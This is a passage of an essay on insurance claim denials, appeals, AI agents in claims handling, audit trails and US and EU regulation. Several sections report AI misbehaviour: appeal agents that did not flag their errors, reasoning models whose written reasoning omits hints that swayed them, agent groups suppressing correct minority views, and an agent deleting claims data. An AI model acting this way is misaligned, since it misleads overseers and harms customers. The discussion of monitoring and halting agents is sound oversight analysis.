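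A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence available. The doctor may have sent a missing document with the appeal. An insurer may also reverse a denial to avoid an independent review, because losing that review can lower the plan's quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) raises this possibility for nursing facilities.

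But fear of the independent reviewer can't be the whole explanation, because the same reviewer handles disputes over inpatient rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, where companies reversed only 43% and 36% of appealed denials. Some of the gap may be due to cost. KFF puts the average Medicare payment at $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for a long-term care hospital, so an insurer loses less money by conceding a nursing-facility case. The nursing-facility denials may also have been less justified, but the overturn rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

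### Who appeals

The overturn rate on appeal can be much higher than the error rate among all denials, because patients may be more likely to appeal a wrong denial than a correct one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 denials are wrong. Patients appeal 30% of the wrong denials, because their doctors urge them to, but only 1% of the correct ones. That makes 39 appeals, of which 30 succeed. The overturn rate is 77%, although only 10% of the denials were wrong. If patients appealed wrong and correct denials equally often, the overturn rate would also be 10%.

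The money at stake also affects whether patients appeal. They appealed 18% of denials for skilled nursing facilities, 31% for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals, and the cost of care rises in the same order. Appeals for long-term care hospitals succeeded least often, so the strength of a case isn't the only reason patients appeal.

Many people don't know that they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Awareness was lowest among Marketplace customers, at 34%. Only one in ten of those who had a problem with their insurance filed a formal appeal. *Are patients giving up on prior authorization denials they could win?* (Shryock, 2026) reports a survey in which most patients who faced a delay or denial abandoned the care, while nearly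 half of those who appealed won.

Illness also makes appealing harder, and a patient in a nursing home often depends on relatives to meet the noon deadline. Gene Lokken's family appealed and lost, according to ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023).

In chained decisions, the most important difference between appeals and denials as a whole is that people appeal the mistakes they can see. A patient can tell that she still can't climb stairs, but not that a clerk recorded the wrong living situation three steps earlier. Errors made early in the chain are therefore likely to be rarer among appeals than among denials, and an insurer that studies only its appeals will underestimate them.

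The number of appeals can rise without the appeals getting weaker. Clark (2026) reports in *Huge Rates of Insurance Denials Get Overturned by Independent Review Experts* that New York's external appeals rose from 4,128 in 2019 to 9,805 in 2025, while the overturn rate rose from 38% to 52.5%. The number of reversals therefore more than tripled. If patients had been appealing nearly all the strong cases before, the extra appeals should have lowered the overturn rate. Either many good cases had gone unappealed, or insurers' denials got worse.

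### Sampling the denials nobody appealed

An insurer could settle much of this by checking a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. Suppose it draws 400 and finds that 40 of them, or 10%, were wrong. The usual margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 2.9 percentage points

The true share is therefore probably between 7% and 13%. In the example with 100,000 denials and 200 appeals, the possible range was almost 100 points wide. Sampling 400 files narrows it to about six. The margin would be nearly the same for a million denials, because it depends mainly on the sample size. At the earlier rate of $150 an hour, reviewing all 400 files for an hour each would cost $60,000, less than the average Medicare payment for four stays in a skilled nursing facility.

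HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined random samples of 250 prior-authorization denials and 250 payment denials that 15 large companies issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts checked every file, and physicians read the medical records in some of them. They found that 13% of the prior-authorization denials and 18% of the payment denials were for requests that met the rules.

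According to KFF's data, patients appealed 7.5% of prior-authorization denials in 2019 and won more than eight in ten of those appeals. Applying that success rate to every denial would overestimate the 13% error rate about sixfold. Only about 6 in every 100 denials were reversed on appeal, so counting just the reversals would miss at least half of the errors.

Together, the two sources give a rough estimate of the error rate among unappealed denials. Of every 100 denials, patients left 92 or 93 unappealed. If all 6 reversals were among the 13 wrong denials, the other 7 were mostly among the unappealed ones, an error rate of about 8%. If the reversals depended on new documents and the original denials had been correct, nearly all 13 errors could be among the unappealed denials, a rate of about 14%. One week in 2019 can't establish today's rate, and the figures cover all kinds of care, but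 this estimate is far narrower than any the overturn rate alone could provide.

In the sample, some insurers had wrongly denied requests because they applied clinical criteria that Medicare doesn't use, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others said documents were missing when the file already contained enough to approve the request. Most of the wrong payment denials happened because employees overlooked something or because systems were incorrectly programmed or updated. An insurer can correct a wrongly programmed rule for everyone at once, but only after it learns of the error.

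An audit can still miss errors such as Ruth Keller's wrong roof year if the reviewers read only the insurer's file. They would have to check the inputs for at least some of the 400 cases against a source outside the chain, such as a building permit or the clinic's own notes. A general sample can also be too small to test one supplier. If a particular roof score influenced 2% of denials, only about eight of the 400 files would involve it, so the insurer should sample those cases separately.

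No published audit of this kind covers nursing-home denials since naviHealth began managing them for UnitedHealth. One may follow, because the inspector general plans an in-depth review of a sample of post-acute care case files, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*.

### When the decision changes and the score doesn't

Suppose Keller appeals with the permit for her 2018 roof, and the insurer pays for the hail damage. The employee who handles the appeal can pay the claim but may not be able to edit the underwriting record. If that record still lists the roof's year as 2008, the renewal system will add the hail exclusion again, and she will have to appeal again after the next hailstorm.

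If one faulty rule caused 1,000 wrong prior-authorization denials in Medicare Advantage, about 93 patients would get a different decision at the 2024 rates for appeals and reversals, and the other 907 denials would stand. If the rule affected Marketplace claims instead, only about one patient in 1,000 would get a different decision. Each reversal would look like an isolated success unless somebody asked whether the cases had a common cause. Cigna eventually paid for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, but the payment by itself didn't add his reason for the test to the PxDx list.

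A dispute over a consumer report has the opposite weakness, because it can correct the record without changing the decision. If a data company removes another driver's trips from a customer's report, it must tell insurers that recently received the report only if the customer asks it to. As with the GM data, a correction doesn't by itself change a premium. A customer who gets her score corrected through a dispute may therefore need to file a separate complaint to get her premium corrected.

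An insurer could use appeals to find errors in its own systems by recording a cause for every reversal. A reversal marked "new document received" would need no further action. One marked "wrong roof year on application" would send the case back to underwriting and start a search for other policies from the same broker. This takes more work than just paying the claim, but without it the insurer learns almost nothing about its systems from an appeal.

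### Appeals that AI writes

Patients and doctors can now use AI to write appeals. KFF describes tools, some free and some paid, that draft a letter from a patient's medical information, plan documents and clinical guidelines. These tools could help most by getting more people to appeal, since so few do. Writing a letter that cites the right policy used to take hours or require a lawyer, and a language model can draft one in minutes.

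No controlled comparison in this literature shows how often such letters succeed. Their success may be limited because the outcome of an appeal often depends on facts missing from the patient's description, such as the contract or the medical history. Patients may not know who funds their plan. Gartner (2025), in *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, collected 8,311 legal, medical and insurance documents and used past cases from New York and California to train models that predict the result of an external appeal. Because of the missing facts, Gartner gave the models a third answer besides "overturned" and "upheld", for descriptions with too little information. Some denials are easier to predict. In California, reviewers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials of one hepatitis C drug in state-regulated commercial plans.

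A prediction like that could persuade someone with a good case to appeal. But the models were trained on data from people who had already reached external review, so a low predicted chance of success may mislead patients unlike them.

A letter-writing tool also starts from the denial letter, so in Keller's case it would probably generate an argument about hail. A better tool would first prompt her to request the insurer's file, then compare its dates and codes with her own records. It would also have to avoid inventing symptoms or treatments, since one false statement could damage an honest patient's case. KFF notes that the federal health privacy law doesn't cover technology companies as such, so patients who upload their records may lose some protection.

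### Appeals that AI reviews

Cheap appeal letters will put pressure on insurers to spend less on reviewing each appeal. If patients appealed 10% of 100,000 denials instead of 0.3%, the insurer would have to read 10,000 appeals instead of 300. At an hour each and $150 an hour, the cost would rise from $45,000 to $1.5 million. Some of that money would go toward correcting the insurer's own mistakes, but the insurer will be tempted to hand the reviews to an AI agent.

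In *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, Seck (2026) tested three automated systems for deciding appeals on 11 prior-authorization cases. Two simpler agents decided 55% and 45% of the cases correctly. They tended to overturn denials whether or not the patient met the criteria, and did not flag their errors. Seck's system, which separates the work into steps such as gathering evidence, checking rules and challenging the draft, decided 91% correctly. It also held its errors for a person to review before any decision took effect.

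That last feature is more valuable than the score. A system that gets 10 of 11 cases right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%. The paper also describes errors in two cases, which doesn't fit a score of 10 out of 11. An insurer might also respond to a bias towards patients by adjusting the agent's instructions until it upheld more denials. A bias towards denials would be harder to notice, because patients who lose an appeal seldom go further.

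The greater danger is an appeal agent that shares a model or a file with the system that issued the denial. Such an agent could repeat the original error, like the fraud screen that copies the first one. An insurer could reduce the risk by letting AI grant appeals but not reject them, and by having the agent check any fact the customer disputes against outside sources.

AI is better suited to comparing thousands of appeals, which people do badly. A program could detect that 30 customers in different states had all disputed the same supplier's photographs, even if each employee had seen only one of the complaints.

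### What a denial notice has to say

A private health plan must already give the specific reason for a denial, cite the plan terms it applied and explain how to appeal. It must also provide the diagnosis and treatment codes if the patient asks. But a notice can meet requirements like these and still describe only the last step in a chain of decisions. For example, "Your policy excludes hail damage" can be a specific and true reason without explaining how the exclusion got into the policy.

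To be useful, a notice has to let the customer find a wrong input. One way to decide what to include is to ask which facts would have changed the decision if they had been different. Keller would see the mistake at once if her notice said, "We denied your claim because your policy excludes hail damage to roofs that were more than fifteen years old when the policy began. Your application gives 2008 as the year of installation. If that is wrong, please send a permit or a roofer's invoice."

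This test fails when two steps would each have led to a denial. Suppose the insurer also believes, wrongly, that Keller reported the damage too late. Correcting the roof year or the report date alone wouldn't change the decision, so a test that changes one fact at a time would list neither. The notice must therefore give every ground that would have been enough by itself, with the facts behind each. Otherwise Keller could win on the roof year and then be denied for late reporting. KFF describes this happening with medical claims, where an insurer may reject a claim because of a misspelled name, then reject the corrected version because the plan doesn't cover the service. If each appeal takes 30 days, three grounds disclosed one at a time take 90 days to resolve instead of 30.

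When a purchased score contributed to the decision, the notice should also give the score, its date, its supplier and the main facts behind it, and say whether the customer should dispute them with the supplier, the insurer or both. For a nursing-home patient, it should state the forecast discharge date, the living situation and physical function that the program assumed, and which medical records the doctor read. These details should be in the first notice, because a patient with a day to appeal can't wait for a second letter.

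Insurers can object that a model may use hundreds of inputs, that suppliers regard their formulas as trade secrets, and that a detailed explanation would help people commit fraud. The first two objections have limited force, because the customer needs the facts about herself, not the model's weights. The third is stronger, because revealing exactly which pattern triggered a fraud flag makes the next false claim easier to write. But the insurer could keep the pattern and the cutoff secret and still tell Keller that her photographs show a newer roof than the one in its file, which would give an honest customer the chance to explain the difference.

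## Audit trails and the correction of past decisions

An audit trail is a record that lets someone reconstruct which inputs, systems and people produced a decision. An insurer can tell Ruth Keller that the year 2008 came from her application only if it recorded that source when it excluded hail damage. The trail helps a customer dispute her own case and lets the insurer find everyone else affected by the same fault.

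### What to record at each step

The table lists what an insurer would need to keep, using the step that added Keller's hail exclusion.

| Item | Keller's hail exclusion |
|---|---|
| Input, with its source and date | Roof year 2008, from the broker's entry on her 2025 application |
| Person or property the input describes | Keller's house, which the system found by street address |
| System version and instructions | The version of the underwriting rules in force that day |
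| Output, with its probability | Roof age of seventeen years (a fixed rule gives no probability) |
| Rule applied | No hail coverage for roofs older than fifteen years |
| Reviewer, time spent and changes made | No reviewer |
| Reason given to the customer | A hail exclusion, without the roof year |

A reviewer who saw that the year came from a single typed entry that nobody had checked would know to look for a building permit. For a roof score, the reviewer could tell from the date whether the photograph was old, and from the property match whether it showed the neighbor's house.

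The version of a system that made a decision is harder to record for an AI agent than for a fixed rule. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told the NAIC's working group that a modern AI system may include the model, its instructions, the information it retrieves, its memory, its tools and its permissions. A change to any of these can change the output. He cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute on multistep cyberattacks, in which models performed 59% better with ten times the computing budget and no retraining. An insurer that recorded only the model's name would have no record of such a change.

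Insurers also need to test the probabilities an agent states. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, list misstated confidence among the common failings of language models. If an agent reports 90% confidence in each of 1,000 diagnosis codes, the insurer should check whether about 900 are right.

The agents must not be able to edit or delete the record. Nevada's representative in the NAIC discussion gave the example of an agent that permanently deletes an insurer's claims data to free up storage space. Seck's system for deciding appeals uses a hash chain to detect later changes. Each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone alters an old entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next. This works as long as nobody can rewrite the whole chain, but it can't detect entries that were wrong from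 the start.

### One claim with and without the record

Suppose a pipe bursts in Keller's kitchen. Her contractor estimates $7,200, then finds rot under the floor and sends a revised estimate of $9,600. Her policy covers up to $10,000 of such damage, because she raised the limit from $5,000 at her last renewal. The policy has a $2,000 deductible, which the insurer must subtract from the loss before applying the limit. The insurer should pay $7,600.

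Three of the four agents handling the claim make a mistake. The document reader uses the first estimate. The policy checker opens last year's policy and finds the $5,000 limit. An employee rewrote the assessor's instructions in January, so it applies the limit before subtracting the deductible and gets $3,000. The letter writer accurately explains that the insurer will pay the $5,000 limit minus the $2,000 deductible.

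If the insurer keeps only the letter, Keller can find one mistake. She remembers raising her limit and appeals with her renewal papers. An employee corrects the limit, and the payment rises to $5,200. She is still $2,400 short, but the $7,200 estimate wasn't in the first letter. The assessor's mistake no longer affects her claim, because the order of the two calculations doesn't matter when the loss is below the limit, but it will continue to reduce other customers' payments.

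With a full record, a reviewer could find all three:

| Agent | Entry in the record | Mistake it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Used the estimate for $7,200; the file also holds a later one for $9,600 | Old estimate |
| Policy checker | Used a policy that expired before the pipe burst | Old limit |
| Assessor | Followed instructions, changed in January, to apply the limit first | Wrong order of calculation |
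| Letter writer | Received $3,000 and reported $3,000 | None |

The record would not help if the contractor had typed $6,900 instead of $9,600, since every entry would agree with the document.

The insurer should also keep the messages that agents send each other, because a final answer can leave out a correct objection. Seck cites research by Gu and colleagues on 3,600 medical cases, in which groups of agents suppressed correct minority opinions in 24–38% of cases, depending on the data.

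Few employees will have time to read such records in full, but a program can search them. Ma and colleagues built an agent that reads a workflow's messages, tool calls and record updates and looks for the handoff where the workflow first broke a company rule. The agent must cite the steps that support its finding. A program checks that those steps exist, and a separate assessment checks whether they prove the violation. If they don't, the finding is treated only as a lead. An insurer would want similar checks before attributing thousands of denials to one step.

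### Why an agent's explanation can mislead

If an insurer asks the assessor model to explain its $3,000 figure, the model generates a new explanation from the file and the question. That explanation might leave out what determined the amount.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The models wrote this reasoning before they answered, so recording an agent's reasoning as it works can still leave out what influenced its decision.

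Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the AI evaluator METR gave models clues too complicated to use without written reasoning, and that reasoning nearly always showed that the models had used them. An auditor may therefore find it easier to trace an agent's arithmetic than its impressions. If an address or a badly spelled letter makes an agent more suspicious of a claim, its explanation might mention only the photographs. Newer models have surpassed those in both studies, so an insurer would have to test the models it uses.

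Seck argues that each step should produce its own entry as it runs, because a trail assembled afterwards from prompts and outputs does not record the reasoning itself. Recording each step as it runs prevents an agent from inventing a history later. But the entries are still largely text from a language model, so they have the same weakness as the reasoning in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

A more reliable test is to change an input and run the step again. The insurer could run a stored claim through its fraud-screening agent 20 times unchanged and 20 times with only the address changed. If the second set produces many more flags, the address affects the result, regardless of the agent's explanations. The insurer needs to repeat the runs because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The test covers only the factors that someone thinks to change, and it requires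 the original model. Vendors retire old versions, so an insurer needs a contract that preserves access for as long as customers can dispute the decisions.

### Finding and redoing the affected decisions

Suppose an employee discovers in March that the assessor's January instructions were wrong. The audit trail shows that the assessor used them on 4,000 water claims. They changed the payment only when the loss was greater than the limit, and each of those customers was underpaid by:

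shortfall = the smaller of the deductible and (loss − limit)

If 300 losses were over the limit, 240 of them by at least the $2,000 deductible and the other 60 by an average of $1,000, the insurer owes $540,000. A program could calculate this in minutes. If nobody had recorded which instructions the assessor used, employees might have to reopen all 4,000 claims, which would take 2,000 hours at half an hour each.

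A wrong input can be harder to trace because it spreads. Keller's roof year led to a hail exclusion, then a denied claim, then an entry in the claims database that other insurers consult. If each record lists the earlier records it was based on, a program can trace the broker's entry to all three. The insurer then has to send a correction to LexisNexis as well as fix its own files. It should also check its agents' memory. Imsirovic asked whether a company can correct or delete what an agent carries from one task to the next. An agent that still has 2008 stored as the roof year could repeat the error after the records are corrected.

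When the insurer decides the cases again, it should replace only the faulty part of the original system. If it ran last year's claims through this year's agents, some results would change for unrelated reasons, and nobody could tell which changes corrected the fault. Some corrected results will be worse for the customer. There is a good argument for letting those customers keep any money already paid to them, since they relied on the insurer's decision and may have spent it.

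The order of corrections also matters, because a patient whose care is about to end can't wait for an insurer to finish recalculating old premiums. A refund can cover the extra premium a homeowner paid another insurer after being refused, but it can't make up for therapy a patient missed. The insurer can at least approve the therapy if it would still help.

Customers need a letter that lists the error, the old and new decisions, the amount owed and the steps for objecting. People whose records are too incomplete to check should also get a letter, because they may have documents the insurer lacks.

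### What US regulators require

Most states that have acted on AI in insurance have adopted NAIC's model bulletin, while California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own rules or guidance, according to a list from NAIC (2026). The bulletin calls for a written program to govern AI. It also warns insurers that regulators may ask for details of their data sources, model testing and vendor contracts.

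Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, notes that the bulletin encourages tests for errors and bias but places no direct requirements on vendors. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's version, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), defines the degree of potential harm to consumers by its economic severity. That definition suits financial harm, such as an underpaid roof claim, better than physical harm, such as a patient losing the ability to walk.

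NAIC's draft questionnaire is more specific, letting regulators request a model's version number, the dates it went into use and was last tested, and the vendor behind each type of data. They can also ask how the company finds and resolves errors, how it assesses whether a system's actions are reversible, and whether it has ever had to pay restitution over the model. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* adds that regulators are looking at change histories and at whether a company can audit and explain an AI-generated outcome.

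These questions mostly concern models, not individual decisions. An insurer could give the version number and vendor of its roof model and still be unable to list the customers who lost coverage because of it. A regulator could check individual decisions too by picking 20 denials at random and giving the insurer a week to produce the full record of each.

Colorado has gone further than the bulletin with a binding regulation. It applied to life insurers from November 2023, and an amendment that took effect in October 2025 extended it to private car insurance and health benefit plans. It covers outside consumer data, such as credit scores and purchasing habits, and the models that use them. Insurers must keep an up-to-date inventory of both, with version control, and document major changes, tests for unfair discrimination, performance monitoring and how they choose vendors. The inventory would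 help an insurer identify which model was in use on a given day. The regulation wouldn't help Keller with her roof, because it doesn't cover home insurance and the inventory isn't a log of decisions.

More requirements may follow. Rodriguez reported in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (December 2026) that Connecticut also wants insurers to be able to halt unauthorized AI actions. California is surveying insurers about their AI and vendors and will use the answers, due December 30, to decide whether it needs new safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

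### Europe's logging rules

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Developers must design these systems to log events automatically, and both developers and the insurers using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. People can request an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

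These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Even then, the rules will leave gaps. They don't classify home or car insurance as high-risk, and a private health insurer's claims system may also fall outside the category, because the Act refers to risk assessment and pricing. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act doesn't specify that every handoff must be logged. Six months is also a short time to keep logs. A US claims database keeps a denial for seven years, so an insurer that deleted its logs after six months could be unable to explain the denial for the remaining six and a half years.

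### Records that vendors hold

Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organization governs every agent, such as an internal claims pipeline, from systems that several organizations share. An insurer can require any agent in its own pipeline to keep a log, but it has to negotiate for records from the agents of an imagery company or a hospital.

A useful contract would require the vendor to label every score with a version number and the date of the underlying data, give notice before an update, and report any fault it discovers later. It would also let the insurer test the system. Imsirovic said that testing rights and notice of updates can be hard to obtain. Small insurers have the least bargaining power, and Sullivan & Cromwell says this concern led the NAIC to set up a group to develop a framework for overseeing vendors of data and models.

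An insurer that can't get these terms can still save every request it sends and every answer it receives. It can also submit the same 200 test photographs every week, if the vendor accepts them. If their roof scores change, the vendor has probably changed its model, and the insurer can compare recent decisions with older ones before it relies on more scores.

### Objections to keeping full records

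Privacy is the most serious objection. A complete trail for a health claim could put medical notes, a home address and a reviewer's comments in one place, where a thief or a curious employee could find them. The insurer can reduce this risk by storing each document once, with strict limits on access, and putting only a reference and a hash in the trail. When the time for disputes has passed, it can delete the document without breaking the chain, but nobody can then reconstruct the decision.

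Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to keep no record, since a log can stay confidential. An insurer can record the version number, inputs and score of a vendor's tool without knowing its formula. The judge in the UnitedHealth case made a similar distinction when she ordered the company to produce records of nH Predict's design and use but not its source code.

Audit trails are cheap to store. If an insurer handles one million claims a year and four agents each write a 50-kilobyte entry for every claim, a year's entries take up 200 gigabytes. Storing them would cost $4 a month at a monthly rate of two cents per gigabyte. Photographs take up far more space, but insurers usually keep those anyway.

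Labor costs much more, especially when an insurer has to connect old systems that were never designed to share records. In comments published by NAIC, one trade group asked NAIC to drop the questionnaire's section on data because answering would be an "overly burdensome manual process". Groups representing most kinds of insurers also sent NAIC a joint letter asking it to make the trial voluntary, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. The objection about burden is reasonable for existing systems, but engineers can build the log into new agents from the start, and the insurer can then answer many such questions with a search.

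Insurers also fear, with reason, that detailed records will help people sue them. In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, lawyers advise policyholders to seek data on how an insurer trained its AI. They suggest that software designed to optimize payouts could support a bad-faith claim, which alleges that the insurer treated its customer unfairly.

But records can also help an insurer defend itself. Cigna defeated three patients' challenges to PxDx partly by showing that it had no PxDx letters on file for them. If UnitedHealth's doctors did decide each case on the medical evidence, a log of what they read and when they departed from the forecast would be its best defense. An insurer without records avoids some damaging evidence, but it can't disprove a false accusation and may keep repeating a costly mistake.

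The law could make it less risky for companies to disclose faults. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that a federal task force recommended such a change for AI generally. In insurance, a fair version might spare a company extra penalties if it reported a fault promptly and repaid everyone affected. If the law protected companies without requiring repayment, customers would be worse off than they are now.

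### When to stop the agents

Correcting decisions is expensive, so an insurer should also decide in advance what will make it stop a chain. Imsirovic told the working group that monitoring should lead to action, and that "a dashboard that never changes anything is weak evidence". Waiting for the agents to report their own problems would be unwise, since the two simpler agents in Seck's test of appeals gave no warning of their errors.

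Some events justify an immediate halt:

- An agent tries to do something it has no permission to do.
- Total payments on a claim exceed the cap.
- A model or its instructions change without approval.
- The log stops recording.

Stopping payments quickly is becoming more important. Imsirovic cited research by the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England that found the number of servers offering agents tools to make payments had grown from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

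A jump in denials requires a threshold, because the number varies from week to week. If an insurer normally denies 8% of 1,000 weekly claims, it should expect 80 denials, with a standard deviation of:

√(1,000 × 0.08 × 0.92) = 8.6

An alarm at 106 denials, about three standard deviations above the average, would go off by chance roughly once a decade. But a fault that affects only one type of claim might not trigger it. If 50 of the 1,000 claims are for hail and denials among them rise from 4 to 25, the total reaches only 101. The insurer therefore needs separate counts for each type of claim, vendor and system version. It also needs someone to check for causes other than a fault, such as a storm just outside the policy dates.

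A rise in overturned appeals is stronger evidence that denials are wrong, but it comes late. At the Marketplace appeal rate of 0.3%, 10,000 denials lead to only 30 appeals, and a plan may take a month or more to decide each one. Three reversals in a week with the same recorded cause should prompt an investigation, even if the overall rate looks normal. Neither signal will reveal a fault that has been there since the first day, because its effects are already in the average, so only random audits are likely to find it.

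In a partial halt, the insurer could hold denials, exclusions and large payments for employees to decide, while agents continue to pay small claims that the fault can't affect. Vermont's representative in the NAIC discussion compared this to planning for the sudden loss of a key employee. If people need 20 minutes for each of 1,000 weekly claims, the work takes about 333 hours a week, which would occupy eight or nine full-time adjusters. In its draft, the NAIC asks insurers whether they cut staff when they introduced an AI system. An insurer that no longer employs those adjusters will have a growing backlog from the first day of a halt, and a strong reason to restart the agents before anyone has found the fault.
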